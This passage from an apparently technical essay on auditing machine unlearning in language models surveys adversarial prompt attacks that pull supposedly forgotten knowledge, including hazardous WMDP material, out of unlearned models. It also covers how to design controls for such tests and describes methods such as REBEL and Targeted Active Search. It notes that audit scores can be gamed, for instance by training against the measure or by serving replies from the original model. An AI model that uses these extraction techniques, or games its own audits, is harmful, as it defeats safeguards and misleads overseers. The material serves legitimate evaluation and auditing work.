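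A model can also seem to have forgotten something because it no longer answers in the required form. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, gave unlearned models multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with RMU, only 40% of one model's replies consisted of a single answer letter. About 40% of those were correct, compared with 25% for guessing and 66.5% for the model before unlearning. To check whether the badly formatted replies masked more knowledge, Jang and colleagues looked at the probabilities the model gave to the four letters, which an assessor who sees only the text can't do. They found that, on the whole, the replies didn't mask more knowledge.

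### A test with surrogates and controls

Transferred prompts can still provide useful evidence about a closed model if the assessor settles on them before trying any. For the novel, a sound test would go like this:

1. Write questions about the novel with short answers that are hard to guess and don't appear in the question. Write equally difficult questions about another novel that the closed model clearly knows.
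2. Take open models that know the first novel and unlearn it with several methods. Use a white-box attack to confirm that each copy still holds some of it.
3. Search for prompts on some of the copies.
4. Try the finished prompts on copies made with other methods and keep the ones that work. Reserve a further group of copies to estimate the transfer rate.
5. Fix the prompts, the number of replies per prompt, the judge, its threshold and the result that will count as a success.
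6. Run the prompts on control models that never learned the novel.
7. Run the plain questions, the fixed prompts and the questions about the other novel on the closed model, once.

None of the experiments in the earlier sections followed the whole procedure, though several followed parts of it.

Using surrogates unlearned with several methods matters because a prompt may exploit a weakness that only one method leaves. Jang and colleagues tried a fixed list of changes to the questions, such as rephrasing them as a poem or adding filler text. Hindi filler raised the accuracy of one model unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) from about 30% to 57.3%, and ELM models from other families also recovered some accuracy. Models unlearned with the other seven methods did not improve comparably. An assessor would therefore have discarded the filler as useless after testing only RMU surrogates,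 or overestimated how widely it works after testing only ELM surrogates.

If the publisher complained only about the text of the novel, the control model should have trained on reviews and summaries of it but not on the text. If the company set out to remove all knowledge of the book, the control should have seen neither. It should also be about as capable as the closed model, or it may fail only because it can't follow the prompts. The best design is a pair of models that differ only in whether they trained on the material, like the digit generators of Pham and colleagues.

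Such pairs are expensive, but the closed model can provide a partial control. The assessor puts the same wording around questions about a novel that appeared after the model's training ended. Any correct answers must then come from guessing, or from a web search that the assessor forgot to switch off. This doesn't reveal whether the prompts contain hints about the first novel, so it can't replace a separate control model. (Hints are an even greater concern with learned embeddings, since textual inversion can supply a concept by itself.)

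Controls also show whether the measurement works. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned language models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A common test compares a model's scores on the removed records with its scores on records it has never seen. It reports an AUC, which is 0.5 if the scores don't separate the two groups, and many evaluators treat values far from 0.5 as a sign of failed unlearning. For one model and dataset, the retrained model scored 0.257, so the test would have rejected it even though it had never been fine-tuned on the 200 records.

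The two groups of records had probably differed from the start. When Gulati and Wunder took the comparison records from the same pool as the removed ones, the AUC moved to 0.523. They tried this fix on only one combination, so mismatched records may not explain every such failure. They recommend testing the measure on retrained models first and using it only if the average AUC for those models is between 0.45 and 0.55. An assessor should likewise test the judge of a reactivation attack on a control model's replies. If the judge finds "leaks" there, either the prompts supply the answers or the judge is too lenient.

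Testing the closed model only once reduces false alarms. If a set of prompts has a 5% chance of succeeding on a model that contains no information about the novel, and an assessor tries 20 independent sets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the closed model has kept the knowledge. Let $t$ be the chance that the test succeeds if it has, and $c$ the chance that it succeeds if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the knowledge remains is

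$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,c} \;\text{ after a success,}\qquad \frac{p\,(1-t)}{p\,(1-t) + (1-p)(1-c)} \;\text{ after a failure.}$$

In a hypothetical example, the assessor starts with $p = 70\%$ and estimates $t = 40\%$ from the held-out surrogates and $c = 5\%$ from the control models. A success raises the probability to $0.28/(0.28+0.015)$, or 95%. A failure lowers it only to $0.42/(0.42+0.285)$, or 60%.

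The success is informative because it would be eight times as likely if the knowledge remained as if it had been removed. A failure is fairly likely either way, at 60% with the knowledge and 95% without it. Prompts can fail because the company removed the model's knowledge of the novel, because the surrogates were too different from the closed model, or because a filter blocked the input.

How much a success shows depends on how often the prompts also work on the control models. If they had worked on 30% of the controls, the same success on the closed model would raise the probability only from 70% to 76%, and if they had worked on 40%, the probability wouldn't rise at all. The assessor needs a fair number of controls to justify a figure as low as 5%. Even if the prompts fail on all of 20 independent control models, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. At that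 rate, a success would raise the probability to 87%.

Interpreting a failure depends mainly on the quality of the surrogates. The next table keeps $p$ at 70% and $c$ at 5%.

| Chance of success if the knowledge remains | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 82% | 69% |
| 40% | 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 20% |

A failed attack is persuasive evidence only if the surrogates are very good, and an outsider has trouble showing that they are. Tests on held-out copies of an open model can't settle this, because the closed model may have a different origin, size and unlearning method. The questions about the second novel help a little. If the closed model also can't answer those when they are given the same adversarial wording, the prompts have probably confused it, and the failed attack is very weak evidence.

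Repeating a failed test may add little evidence if the prompts all come from the same surrogates, because a single mismatch with the closed model could make every set fail. Five independent failures would lower the probability from 70% to 19%, but five failures with prompts from the same surrogates might leave it close to 60%.

A successful attack is also evidence only about the information the model outputs. If the model gives the name of a minor character, it has probably kept that name, but it may have lost the rest of the novel.

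### Searching on the closed model itself

An assessor could search for adversarial prompts by querying the closed model directly, without surrogates. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong such a search can be. A second language model, the "hacker", rewrites a question many times, the unlearned model replies to each version, and a judge model scores how much of the forgotten answer each reply reveals. The hacker then rewrites the highest-scoring versions, for up to five rounds.

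They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 400 questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The questions were about the authors the model was supposed to forget. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that needs no reference model. AltPO trains the model to prefer a different plausible answer, and the two "Idk" methods train it to say that it doesn't know. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one reply revealed the answer.

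| Unlearning method | Plain question, one reply | 1,000 replies without refining the prompt | REBEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| IdkNLL | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

For SimNPO, sampling many replies achieved about three quarters of REBEL's gain, so the 60% depends on repeated sampling as well as on clever prompts. On the more resistant models, rewriting the prompts accounted for most of the gain.

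REBEL needs a very large number of queries. It can send up to 4,220 prompts per question, and it sends all of them when it fails to extract the answer. With SimNPO, it failed on 160 of the 400 questions, and those failures alone took more than 675,000 queries. A commercial provider could easily notice this, limit it or charge heavily for it. A fixed test with 40 prompts and ten replies to each needs only 400 queries.

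It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the hacker, because it has access to the correct answer. Its instructions forbid putting the answer in the prompt, but in one published example the rewritten prompts name the city that the unlearned model was supposed to forget. That model had already named the city in response to the plain question, but the judge failed to detect it. Another prompt replaces the word "genre" with one that hints at the answer. Because the authors in TOFU are fictitious, Rybak and colleagues could easily have used a Llama model never trained on TOFU as a control, but they report no such test.

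Running the finished prompts on a control model would reveal hints like these, but it wouldn't account for the thousands of attempts behind each success. The control for a search should be the same search, with the same number of queries, run on a model that never learned the material. This matters even more for REBEL's highest rate, 93% on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where the attacker sees the probability of each option and stops as soon as the right one leads. If a model picked at random each time the attacker reworded the question, ten attempts would produce the right option 94% of the time. Some models evidently don't behave like this, since REBEL reached only 31% and 33% on two of them, but the 93% is hard to interpret without a control.

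Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used REBEL's approach to check a standard score called forget quality. The score is based on a statistical comparison of the unlearned model with one trained only on the retained authors, and a value near 1 means the comparison found no clear difference. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, unlearned with SimNPO, scored 0.999, but adversarial prompts succeeded against it 74.7% of the time, not far below the 87.5% they reached before unlearning.

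The success rate depends on a lenient threshold. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success, whereas Rybak and colleagues' judge treated replies scoring around 0.8 as not leaked. The 74.7% and REBEL's 60% therefore measure different things. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the others, the judge counted a made-up answer as a success. One of these gave the wrong professions for an author's parents and scored 0.739. In the third, the model revealed the right answer, but the reply scored only 0.190. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies to cover a range of cases, so the 70% agreement rate isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

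Prompts that did little more than ask for a full factual answer succeeded 80% of the time on the SimNPO model, while plain questions succeeded 2% of the time on Rybak and colleagues' smaller model. The models and forget sets differed, but the judge's threshold may explain a good part of the gap. The comparison again lacks a control, although a suitable model was used to calculate forget quality. If wrong answers can count as leaks, the prompts might have succeeded often on that model too. Forget quality may also have missed a real difference, since the forget set had only 40 questions.

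Gupta and colleagues matched leakage scores by question and type of prompt and compared them across four unlearning methods. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, so the questions that leaked most under one method were not generally those that leaked most under another. A noisy judge would weaken these correlations, but the low values are a further reason to prepare prompts on more than one kind of unlearned surrogate model.

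Sinha and colleagues' attack, Sleek, comes closer to a fixed test. It uses a support model that still has the forgotten knowledge. This model reasons about a question step by step, and the attacker turns the facts in its reasoning into new questions, which people then check. The attacker can write these questions without access to the target. Of the prompts for a Llama model unlearned with WHP, 62.5% recovered facts about Harry Potter. This rate may overstate what the model remembers, since some of the questions may contain the facts they are meant to recover. One example in the paper asks whether a named teacher taught Harry Potter a named subject, and a model could say yes without remembering anything.

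All of these tests used open models, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed on a commercial product. A direct search on a closed model has the advantage of adapting to the target. A failed direct search is also better evidence of removal than a failed transfer, because poor surrogates can't be the reason. But other assessors may find a direct search difficult to repeat, because two searches can take different paths and the provider may change the model between or during them.

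Fixed prompts are a weaker attack than a direct search against the closed model, but anyone can rerun them on the next version or on a competitor's model. They lose their value if the developer learns what they are and trains against them. An assessor who can use both methods should run the fixed prompts first, before the closed model's responses can influence the choice of prompts, and then search directly if the fixed prompts fail.

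### Finding the forgotten subject

So far the assessor has known which novel to ask about. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider can sometimes discover which subject a model was made to forget. Its attack, Targeted Active Search, looks for questions that the model unexpectedly refuses and doesn't try to recover the forgotten answers.

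The attacker takes names and question templates from prompts that the developer did not try to remove, puts the names into the templates and sends the results to the model. A program scores how much each reply resembles a refusal, using a list of typical phrases and the reply's similarity in meaning to stock refusals. It also keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is. Up to 20% of the queries go to a broad sweep. At least 70% go to combinations that currently look promising, with some randomness so that the search doesn't settle too early. The last 10% retest the leading names on equal terms. The attacker then puts the most suspicious name into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

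Au and colleagues tested the attack on three open models, each unlearned with DPO, NPO or LUNAR, which lead a model to refuse questions about the forget set. When there was one forgotten subject (a name, or a pair of names in PISTOL), the attack identified it every time. It recovered the questions less exactly.

| Benchmark | Candidate names | Queries | Forgotten questions recovered | Recovered questions that were truly forgotten |
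| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUSK | 71 | 500 | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 24, in ordered pairs | 1,000 | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 223 | 5,000 | 87.3% | 57.6% |

With early stopping, the search needed an average of 2,488 queries on TOFU, a reported 99.7% fewer than trying everything. That baseline uses all 3,606 distinct templates in the dataset, but the attack first reduces them to 30. Trying 223 names in 30 templates would take 6,690 queries, so the adaptive search itself saves about 63%.

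An assessor who doesn't know the forget set could use this kind of search to choose a subject to test with surrogates and controls. The search can't replace that test, because a telltale refusal shows where the developer intervened but not whether the model still has the knowledge. On PISTOL, for example, models unlearned with NPO reproduced none of the forgotten answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten questions.

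Refusals from a commercial model would also be harder to interpret, because such models decline questions for legal, medical and safety reasons. Au and colleagues suggest that the approach could reveal other things a developer has trained a model to avoid. Their attacker also has a list that is certain to include the forgotten name. An outsider would have to compile a list, perhaps of many thousands of names, and the developer may have made the model forget only a few of them.

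Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the problem this causes. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are deleted ones, and a detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, and a detector catches 90% of the deleted records but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about 15% of the records it flags would be deleted ones.

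The attack also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they disclose. Au and colleagues mention a clinical assistant whose developer has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses only questions about that link, the refusal can reveal it. Publishing the forget set would also reveal the link, so for personal data it makes more sense to give the set to an auditor in confidence.

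### What auditors could do with more access

Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access for auditors. The first auditor sees only the released model's outputs or prediction errors. The second also has the model from before unlearning and can measure what changed for each record. The third also has the unlearned model's parameters and gradients.

For reactivation attacks, having both the original and unlearned models would remove much of the uncertainty. The auditor could prepare prompts on the original model, since Yuan and colleagues found that this worked about as well as preparing them on the unlearned one, at least for NPO. With the weights, the auditor could also run a white-box attack and turn off any filters. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that checking whether a model still produces the forgotten content gives the weakest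 guarantee, and compares white-box audits to reading a program's source code rather than only trying to break in. For example, Jang and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the correct answers from the models' internal representations. The classifiers did well on the ELM model once Hindi filler preceded the question, but found nothing useful in the RMU model. But an auditor may find traces inside a model that no prompt would bring out, and whether those matter depends on what the developer promised to remove.

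Having both models also allows a more complete verdict. Besides the AUC test, Gulati and Wunder require that unlearning raise the model's error on the deleted records by at least half as much as retraining does, while the error on the retained records changes by no more than a fifth of that amount. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, may rise by at most 10% on retained and held-out text. They tried several settings of three unlearning methods on a model and dataset for which the AUC test had proved sound, and none passed. This audit requires retrained models, which was practical here because they removed records only from a short round of fine-tuning. Retraining would usually be too expensive for removing material from a large model's original training.

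Tiwary and colleagues propose that the provider instead compute the evidence and hand over the result, using the gap $G$ between the original and unlearned models. If $G$ is large for the user's data and small for everything else, the provider can show that it treated that data differently. But they also introduce a training step, GapWiden, that directly increases $G$ on the data to be forgotten. A good score could therefore mean only that the provider trained the model to score well, and with GapVeil the product would still generate its replies with the original model. An auditor would need to examine the product as users receive it and choose tests that the provider hadn't trained for.

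Developers have understandable reasons to limit access. The weights are valuable and easy to copy. The original model still contains the private or dangerous material that unlearning was supposed to remove, and keeping it for auditors prolongs the risk. Comparing the original model with the unlearned one can also reveal whose data the developer deleted, even when the unlearned model alone does not.

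The developer could expose less by running an auditor's fixed prompts on the model with the filters off and returning the replies, or by letting the auditor work on the developer's own computers. Even the first option would help distinguish the effect of a filter from that of a change in the weights, although the auditor would have to trust that the developer had tested the right model and would need new prompts for the next test.

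European law doesn't specify which of these an auditor should get. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to erase personal data, but Gulati and Wunder point out that it doesn't define how to test a trained model for data that remains.
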